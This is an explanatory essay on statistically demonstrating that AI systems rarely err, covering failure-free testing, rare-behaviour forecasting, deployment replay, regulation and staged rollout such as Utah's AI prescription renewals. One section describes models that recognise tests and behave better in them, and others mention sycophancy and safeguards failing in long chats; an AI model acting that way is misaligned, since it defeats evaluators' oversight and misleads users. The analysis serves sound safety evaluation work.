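If other sources declined, comparing a system with what the user would do otherwise would become misleading. The system would look better as the alternatives got worse, even though it hadn't improved and people were no better informed.

### New users and new tasks

A failure rate applies to a particular mix of uses, which engineers call the system's operational profile. Growth tends to change that mix. Suppose a system's first customers use it a million times a month, and it fails once in 1,000 uses. Use then grows tenfold, but two million of the ten million monthly uses are of a new kind, on which the system fails once in 100. If the failure rate on the other eight million stays the same, monthly errors rise from 1,000 to 28,000, a 28-fold increase.

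After withdrawing a GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of even a year earlier. Agreeing too readily with the user is a nuisance when an office worker wants comments on an email, but it can be dangerous when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication.

People may also use a system for longer than its makers expected. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards could break down in long conversations. It later built a test from difficult long conversations and estimated that its newest models were over 95% reliable on it. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours about wanting to die is more likely to encounter this weakness than someone who asks it for a recipe, so an average across all conversations is a poor measure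 of that person's risk.

Some new users have more to gain from the system than the first users did, because their alternatives are poorer. Wider use can therefore raise the average benefit as well as the average harm, and a test on the system's first customers doesn't measure either change.

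## How much testing would show that serious errors are rare enough?

Before the online shop lets its refund agent work alone, it can run the agent on a batch of past complaints and check the results. A perfect result wouldn't show that the agent never fails, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 refunds will usually get through 100 without a mistake. The lowest failure rate the shop can infer depends mainly on how many complaints it used in the test.

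### The rule of three

If an agent fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The shop can rule out any failure rate that would have given the agent less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

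p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure let the shop say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 let it say that the rate is below 0.1%. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. The chance that this agent's failure rate is below 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how reliable such agents usually are.

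*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the exact formula to software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-service tills. The software must stop about 60 under-age customers in a row to show that it lets through fewer than 5% of them. The number rises to 600 for 0.5% and 1,500 for 0.2%.

The same formula gives the amount of testing needed for the earlier reliance thresholds. The fourth row is for an owner who considers an average error as bad as losing $1,000.

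| Use | Highest acceptable failure rate | Tests without failure (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email draft unread | 60% | 4 |
| Acting on a tax answer | 25% | 11 |
| Paying a refund unchecked | 7.4% | 39 |
| Paying a refund unchecked, if errors are much worse | 0.4% | 751 |
| Any use where only one failure in a million is acceptable | 0.0001% | 3 million |

The first three rows give some support to wide use, because an afternoon of checking is enough to justify many everyday uses if the test cases are a fair sample of the user's own. But 39 correct refunds provide almost no evidence about an error that happens once in 100,000 refunds and empties the shop's bank account.

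A system also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing a test that allows no failures. If the target is one failure in 1,000, an agent that fails once in 2,000 refunds is twice as good as required but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a report on testing AI for driverless trains, gives a standard formula for the length of such a test. About 31,500 tests would give the agent that fails once in 2,000 refunds a 95% chance of passing, and one that only just misses the target a 5% chance.

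### What a perfect exam score would show

No model has answered all 544 questions on Humanity's First Exam correctly on four attempts each. If one did, it would have given 2,176 answers without a mistake, and its failure rate would be below 0.14% by the rule of three.

That calculation treats every answer as an independent test. A model that counts the mugs in a picture correctly once will probably do so again, so the second attempt adds little information. The four questions in each family also share the same logic. Treating each of the 136 families as one test gives a bound of 2.2%, which is 16 times as high. This bound applies to the share of families in which the model would make at least one mistake in 16 answers. The failure rate per answer could be nearly as high if a model that failed one question in a family tended to fail all of them, but it would be much lower if the mistakes were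 scattered.

Neither figure would apply to everyday questions, because the exam's writers deliberately looked for questions that models get wrong.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists some of the targets of the time. The best known was less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for a civil airliner. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

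The table compares that target with other targets from the same period and from nuclear power. A "demand" is an occasion when a protection system has to act, for example by shutting down a reactor.

| System | Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free testing needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B nuclear power station, software-based protection | 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
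| Sizewell B, hardwired backup | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Civil airliner | 1 per billion hours | 342,000 years |
| Safety processor for urban trains | 1 per trillion hours | 342 million years |

Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and one failure would be too few for a good estimate.

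Littlewood and Strigini express the difficulty in another way. Suppose someone starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

A system that has run without failure therefore has only an even chance of running as long again without failing. By the same reasoning, an agent that has handled 3,000 refunds perfectly has a 50% chance of handling the next 3,000 perfectly and a 9% chance of handling the next 30,000 perfectly.

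Fixing faults makes software more reliable, but by less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

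Driverless cars pose a similar testing problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

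By June 2026 the taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, very close to the first figure. But it drove those miles while already running a taxi service, so they could not have informed the decision to start one. They do provide good evidence about more common harms. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had on the same roads, or about three instead of 58. Developers of other AI systems could likewise measure moderately serious errors first, since these need less testing. They would then have to argue that the most serious errors become rarer as the moderate ones do, which may not be true.

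### Is software that can be copied easier to test?

Language models can be tested faster than aircraft and cars because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli recognised an exception to their argument for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait of a million years falls to 16 days. A shop's refund agent is closer to such a system than to a flight computer. If each simulated refund costs a cent of computing time, three million cost $30,000.

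Someone then has to decide which of the three million refunds were right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. As a result, the main doubts are now whether the simulation is realistic and whether the scoring is correct.

These doubts are greater for language models, because developers often use one model to grade another. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the bound from 3/n to 6/n. If it wrongly rejects one correct refund in 1,000, a test of three million refunds produces about 3,000 false alarms for people to investigate. The worst case is a grader that makes the same mistake about the shop's policy as the agent. It approves that mistake every time, so more tests with the same grader won't reveal it.

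### What other industries add to testing

Nobody tests an airliner for a billion hours before it carries passengers, so engineers also rely on analyzing its design. They keep critical parts simple, change proven designs in small steps, and calculate the reliability of the whole from the known reliability of its parts. They can also prove mathematically that a program matches its specification. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical aviation systems need such proofs, and that engineers must design the systems to make them feasible.

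Littlewood and Strigini give a target of one failure in ten million demands for the whole protection system at Sizewell B, which is the product of the separate targets for the software and its hardwired backup. Engineers could test each part against its own target, but multiplying the two figures is valid only if the parts fail independently. They have to justify that assumption by examining how the parts work.

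Design analysis has limits too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs can contain errors, and that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. They found that combining evidence from testing, design and past projects raised confidence only modestly, leaving it far short of the strictest targets. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

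A defender of AI could rightly reply that society already relies on software whose safety nobody has fully demonstrated. Littlewood and Strigini don't conclude that all such software should be banned. In their 2011 article, they say that a society may set a less strict requirement, at least at first, and treat this openly as a decision about acceptable risk. They also reject any universal limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

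But much of the other evidence that aircraft engineers can use isn't available for language models. As Wiesbrock explains, a neural network has a huge number of parameters, and nobody knows what each one means. When the network mistakes a cat for a dog, there is no faulty line of code for an engineer to find and correct. Engineers also can't calculate the network's reliability from its parts.

The software around a model can be much easier to analyse than the model itself. A programmer can completely check a few lines of ordinary code that block any refund above $20. The shop then doesn't need millions of tests to show that the agent will never pay a $10,000 refund, though it may still need to consider whether the agent could pay thousands of small ones. This approach works when somebody can define the serious error precisely, but no such rule could catch every dangerous piece of tax advice.

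### Tests have to match real use

The rule of three also assumes that testers draw their cases at random from the uses the result is supposed to cover. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a program that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, and measures 86%. Both results are correct for the pictures used, but a customer in Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, would experience an accuracy of 90.7%.

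Testers can fix this by finding out the system's operational profile, or mix of inputs. Wiesbrock's method starts with a structured list of the situations a system could encounter, such as types of track, signals and weather for a driverless train. The tester estimates how often each situation occurs and how the situations depend on each other, since snow, for example, is more likely in cold weather. The tester then divides the situations into finer classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class, and draws test cases in the estimated proportions. The profile can also be used to correct old results, by giving more weight to classes that the old test covered too thinly. In the example above, reweighting by the true proportions of cats and dogs gives both testers 90.7%.

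Even on a representative sample, an average failure rate can hide an unacceptable rate for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a train that may fail to detect at most one in 100 million people on the track. It fails to detect one in ten billion light-skinned people but one in 50 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the train roughly meets its overall target while failing one group. It therefore has to meet the target for each group separately, which multiplies the testing. A shop that wants to show a failure rate below 0.1% for each of 20 kinds of complaint needs 3,000 tests without a failure for each kind, or 60,000 in total.

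The shop can at least estimate its profile from last year's complaints. A general-purpose model has no fixed profile, because users decide what to do with it and find new uses as it improves. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to use a program's reliability in one environment to calculate its reliability in another. So a single failure rate for the model has no clear meaning.

Even a small share of unfamiliar uses can outweigh a large test. If a share u of future uses is of kinds that the test didn't cover, the overall failure rate could be as high as

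(1 − u) × 3/n + u

because the system might fail on all of the new ones. After 30,000 perfect tests the first part is about 0.01%. If just 1% of next year's uses are new, the bound rises to about 1.01%, and a million more tests of the old kinds would barely change it. The system probably won't fail on every new use, but the old tests can't show that.

### When a perfect record stops being reassuring

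Test results may also depend on each other in ways the tester doesn't know about. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to study how much this matters. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a degree of belief about how reliable a system is and updates it as evidence comes in. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs and adopts the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

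The model has two parameters, the failure rate and the probability that a failure on one test will be followed by a failure on the next. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If one failure guarantees another, the system either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

Salako and Zhao applied the model to a nuclear protection system that must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The assessor believed there was a 5% chance that the tests were positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulated, the assessor's conservative confidence in the system rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. If the assessor had been certain that the tests were independent, confidence would have kept rising towards 100%.

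A much simpler, invented example shows why confidence can fall. Before testing its agent, the shop believes there is a 94% chance that the agent is good and fails once in 100,000 refunds, and a 5% chance that it is bad and fails once in 1,000. The remaining 1% is the chance that the agent is bad and a broken scoring program marks everything as correct.

| Tests without a recorded failure | Probability that the agent is good |
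|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 97.0% |
| 10,000 | 98.8% |
| 100,000 | 97.2% |
| 1 million | 0.4% |

Ten thousand tests without an error almost rule out a bad agent with a working scorer. Beyond that, more tests without an error start to suggest that the scorer is broken. Even the good agent would make about ten mistakes in a million refunds, so a broken scorer is a much better explanation for a record with none.

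The shop can check the scoring program by giving it some refunds that the shop knows are wrong. If the program rejects them, the shop can largely dismiss the third possibility, and the perfect record becomes good evidence again. This check can therefore be more useful than making the test longer.

The falling curve depends on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Early results by Salako and Zhao suggest that the curve matters much less if the assessor allows some chance that the software is perfect, but this is hard to justify for a language model. In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, and that in some cases an assessor should be more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none. Even so, each failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed to support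 the same claim.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed or failed. Two models may both refuse 1,000 requests for dangerous information, although one was never close to answering and the other nearly did so several times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to predict failures that haven't happened yet. Their method has four steps:

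1. Choose a behaviour to look for, and collect a sample of queries that might produce it.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response to it will show the behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could calculate the chance of a particular response directly, even when it was too small to observe.
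3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare such high scores are in the sample.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use, and read off the probability for the worst of them.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the extreme values follow approximately this pattern. When they do, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

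| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no failures. The forecast warns that among 100,000 queries, there will probably be one that produces the behaviour every 60 attempts. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each is asked once:

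1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed, because many small probabilities add up.

The researchers tested the method on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and checked forecasts from small samples against the results for larger ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, and 72% of the time across all sample sizes. The average error across all sample sizes was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new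 method.

A factor of ten is a large error for most purposes, but a developer may still be able to judge from such a rough estimate whether to expect a problem in the first week or not for years. The method also worked when Jones and colleagues looked for instructions that made a model choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not predict what a model does with real tools.

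The forecasts assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same mix. People trying to misuse a model change their requests when the first ones fail, so this assumption is weakest for the most dangerous uses. The researchers also tested forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, and ten queries are little evidence that the line stays straight that far. Someone also has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method can't forecast a failure nobody has thought of.

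### Replaying real conversations

Developers with many users can get a realistic mix of queries from those users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this before a new model is released. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. The share of these replies that show each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

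If the developer releases the new model, it repeats the same measurements on the model's real conversations, which is a more direct check than most other tests include. This shows how accurate the forecasts were and whether the model misbehaves in ways missing from the list of misbehaviours.

Replaying old conversations with a new model deals with much of the problem of unrepresentative tests, but it has gaps. Users wrote their messages in response to the old model, and might have replied differently to the new one. In early experiments, simulating several further turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. For agents, the test may not fully reproduce the state of the tools, such as what the payment system contained when a customer complained. People may also bring new tasks to a better model, and these won't appear in old conversations.

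The rule of three also applies to replay. To show that a failure happens in fewer than one reply in a million, the developer has to replay three million conversations without seeing it, using a grader that would detect it. Replay and forecasting could work well together, with real conversations as the queries and the fitted line used to estimate how often rarer failures happen.

### Models that recognise tests

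All these methods would give false reassurance about a model that recognised tests and behaved better in them. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected laboratory emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. Engineers programmed this deliberately, but a language model might learn such a habit in training if it got higher scores for being careful with prompts that looked like tests.

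If a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, only the others provide evidence, and the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − r) × n)

If a model passes 3,000 tests without an error but recognises nine in ten of them as tests, its failure rate could be as high as 1%, rather than 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no upper limit on its failure rate. Salako and Zhao warn about this situation, in which a bad system passes any number of tests.

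Replayed conversations probably give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, because real users wrote them. Tests of agents are harder to disguise. A simulated shop, for example, may have customers with implausible names or a payment system with no history. If a model misbehaves much more often after release than it did in replayed conversations, it may have recognised the tests, though the mix of users may also have changed.

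### Updates that make old results stale

Test results describe the version that the developer tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. To be as confident as before, a tester has to be sure that the fix did no harm, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to achieve this is to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. For a language model, even a small change in training can affect answers on unrelated subjects.

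Old test results still have some value after an update, since most of a model's behaviour may stay the same, but nobody can yet calculate how much of that evidence carries over. So a developer that updates its model every month may need three million new tests a month to keep showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses.

Real use could supply that evidence quickly for a very popular model. A model used a billion times a month reaches three million uses in about two hours. But if the new version fails once in a million uses, about three people will have suffered the failure by then. The online shop handles 20,000 refunds a month, so it would need 12.5 years of perfect refunds to show the same thing. The developer will have replaced the model many times before then.

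## What must be shown today before a system is released or its use is widened?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest law on artificial intelligence so far, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their working lives. Their makers must state that accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires makers to test the systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have chosen in advance to suit the intended purpose.

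Letting makers choose their own threshold makes some sense, because the right threshold depends on the benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one. The Act classes both software that marks exams and software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but there is no reason one figure should suit both. However, makers may be tempted to choose an easy threshold, and nobody can be sure what "appropriate" rules out until regulators or courts have decided some cases.

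Makers don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing trade body Leaseurope.

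### Rules for uses and rules for models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers must document each model and give information to the companies that build on it. If a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

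A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers who follow it decide in advance how much systemic risk they would accept, and release a model only if its risks are below that level. The code focuses on four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation. The postponement did not affect these rules. The news site ComplexDiscovery reported in the summer of 2026 that the EU's AI Office would still get its full enforcement role on 2 August, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments expanded that role.

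Neither set of rules deals with ordinary mistakes in many everyday uses. Drafting emails, answering a designer's tax question and issuing a shop's refunds aren't on the list of high-risk uses. The model behind all three may have to meet the rules on systemic risk, but those are about weapons and cyberattacks, not wrong tax deductions. The designer has to rely mainly on older laws about contracts, negligence and consumer protection, which usually help only after something has gone wrong. Using the same model to rank job applicants would count as high-risk, and an employer that adapted a general chatbot to do this could take on a maker's duties.

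Defenders of the Act can argue that this gap is deliberate, since nobody should need official approval to use a chatbot for email. That argument is good for email but weaker for tax advice, because millions of people may ask for it, even though the expected harm of one answer is small. The list of high-risk uses is based on what a system does and doesn't account for how many people use it.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates software according to its intended use. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and most new devices that carry significant risk need the agency's permission before sale. The same approach applies to generative AI. The FDA sets no general accuracy requirement for it, and judges the evidence for each device against that device's intended use and risks. A general chatbot that its developer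 doesn't offer for medical purposes normally doesn't need this review, even if people ask it about their symptoms every day.

Updates make old test results stale. The FDA partly addresses this by letting a maker submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again. This works best for narrow products, because the maker of a general-purpose model can't list everything an update might change.

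The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another American agency, offers voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of AI, and a 2024 supplement covers generative AI, including its tendency to state falsehoods confidently. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so a shop using AI to handle refunds would have to set its own limit on wrong refunds.

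### When developers hold a model back

Developers' own rules also concentrate on rare disasters. Twelve companies published or updated "frontier safety frameworks" in 2025, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. These documents typically name dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards a company must have before it releases a model that has those capabilities. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include commitments to pause if the company can't put adequate safeguards in place.

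Developers announce benchmark scores and error rates with each new model, but they rarely publish the level of ordinary reliability a model must reach to be released. They can reasonably say that they don't know what each user stands to lose, except when the use is well defined. For example, a developer that sells a refund agent could say, before testing it, what rate of wrong refunds would keep it off the market.

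### Letting outsiders check

Outsiders can test a model before its release only if the developer gives them access. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, have tested leading developers' models this way.

Evaluation by outsiders whom the developer invites is better than relying on the developer's announcement alone, but it is much weaker than bank supervision. A bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate what they look at. The authority behind them can also order the bank to change, a power that invited evaluators don't have over a developer.

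Experts in one survey supported outside checks more strongly than almost anything else they rated. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 specialists in AI and AI policy to take part in autumn 2024, and 166 did. They rated 98 statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for some of the statements.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
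| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy | 1.22 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| A system that exceeds a risk threshold may not be deployed | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
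| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts agreed much more about who should check thresholds than about where to set them. They gave lukewarm support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), thresholds in other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about inferring acceptable risk from the risks people take in daily life, such as driving.

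They were also neutral about a strict rule against deploying a system that exceeds a risk threshold. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor methods for estimating risk. Poor methods are a reason to doubt the estimates, but they don't favour deployment. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a cautious company could set its limit ten times lower.

The survey is a limited guide to everyday reliability. It covered severe risks from advanced AI, not uses such as answering tax questions, and its wording may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. But the disagreement would probably be at least as wide for ordinary uses, where the stakes vary more from user to user.

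### Tests before release and performance afterwards

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem it calls an "evaluation gap." It adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the report also concludes that no combination of current methods eliminates failures, and that AI agents could make failures harder to stop because they act with less supervision.

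Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluators should keep studying AI systems after release, as regulators do with drugs. Trials before approval can't reveal every side effect, especially in groups the trials under-represent or when doctors prescribe a drug for a new use. After approval, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harm to public databases. Reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination led to a warning and changed dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

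General-purpose models need monitoring after release even more than drugs do, because they are meant to be put to new uses. Yet Weidinger and colleagues cite a review which found that, by the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it. They give the example of a model that writes working code which users often misunderstand and apply wrongly. Running the code would not reveal this problem, but monitoring can. Evaluators can then add a test of how easy the code is to understand, and use it to examine the next model more thoroughly before release.

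They don't propose skipping tests before release, which catch some problems more cheaply and before anyone gets hurt. Monitoring can also miss errors that users don't notice, a weakness that the comparison with drugs understates. A patient with chest pain usually sees a doctor, who may report it, but a designer who wrongly leaves out a tax deduction may never find out. Monitoring therefore has to include deliberate checks of a sample of answers, or it will mostly count the errors that users can recognise.

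### Widening use in steps

Staged deployment combines testing with monitoring. An organisation starts with limited use and close review, and relaxes the review or widens the use only if the results are good enough. The online shop could introduce its refund agent like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the clerk checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose refunds | Every refund, before payment |
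| 2 | Pay refunds of up to $20 | Every refund, on the same day |
| 3 | Pay refunds of up to $20 | A random 10% |
| 4 | Also handle larger refunds | Every larger refund before payment, and 10% of the rest |

Larger refunds go back to full review in stage 4 because the record so far covers only small ones. The shop also learns most during full review. In stage 3, the clerk has a chance to catch only a tenth of the errors on average. Customers will report some of the others, but those who received too much money may keep quiet.

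The shop also needs a rule for returning to stage 1, and it should write the rule before it depends on the agent. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 refunds a month and gets 1% wrong, and the clerk recognises every error in her monthly sample of 2,000. She should find about 20 errors. If the shop returns to stage 1 after any month in which she finds more than 30, normal variation will trigger the rule in only about one month in 100. If the agent's failure rate doubles, there is about a 94% chance that the rule will be triggered within a month.

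Such a rule is useless against rare, very costly failures, because the clerk would probably miss the first one. For those, a single incident has to be the trigger, and whoever discovers it has to report it. For example, the shop might suspend the agent after any refund that exceeds the price paid.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began applying this method to a job that usually requires a medical licence. An AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. The pilot covers 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

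A patient proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. If everything fits the medical guidelines, it recommends renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

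The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

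Doctronic must report to the state every month, including any complaints and any patient harm it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no minimum scores.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since made the first phase stricter. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and still needs the office's approval. This is an important improvement because the original list included both vitamin E and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. If patients had requested all 192 drugs on the list equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 renewals would have been for the five that prevent blood clots. But by the rule of three, even 250 renewals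 in a group without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1.2%.

### What the agreement figures mean

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician wanted more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. When the system declined to renew and passed the case on for medical reasons, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called it overly cautious 31% of the time. If that split applies to all the cases it passed on, 100 typical requests went roughly as follows:

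| The system's decision | The physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Pass to a physician | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 9 |

The system's more common mistake was therefore the safer one. The two renewals that neither physician approved matter more, though a physician who wants more information about a renewal hasn't necessarily found it dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's own analyses used a published risk scale and rated the disagreements reported so far as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk.

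The 97% figure flatters the system because the second physician saw only the recommendations that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the other 91%, they might have rejected some of those renewals. The office's newer pilots, in which AI also treats conditions such as mild acne, are stricter. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, and the system can advance only with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are cases it must not handle. Doctronic's system would meet the 95% requirement only if agreement were measured by the 97% figure rather than the 91%.

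Agreement with the system must also be compared with agreement between physicians, who don't always make the same decision about the same request. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they may have accepted the system's recommendations too readily, as people often do when they check AI. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could address both problems by having outside physicians decide before they see the system's answer.

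Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. This might spare patients needless delays, but the 91% agreement rate is for the cautious version. A version that approves more would approve harder cases, so the company should have to establish that version's agreement rate separately, under full review.

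### Doctors' objections

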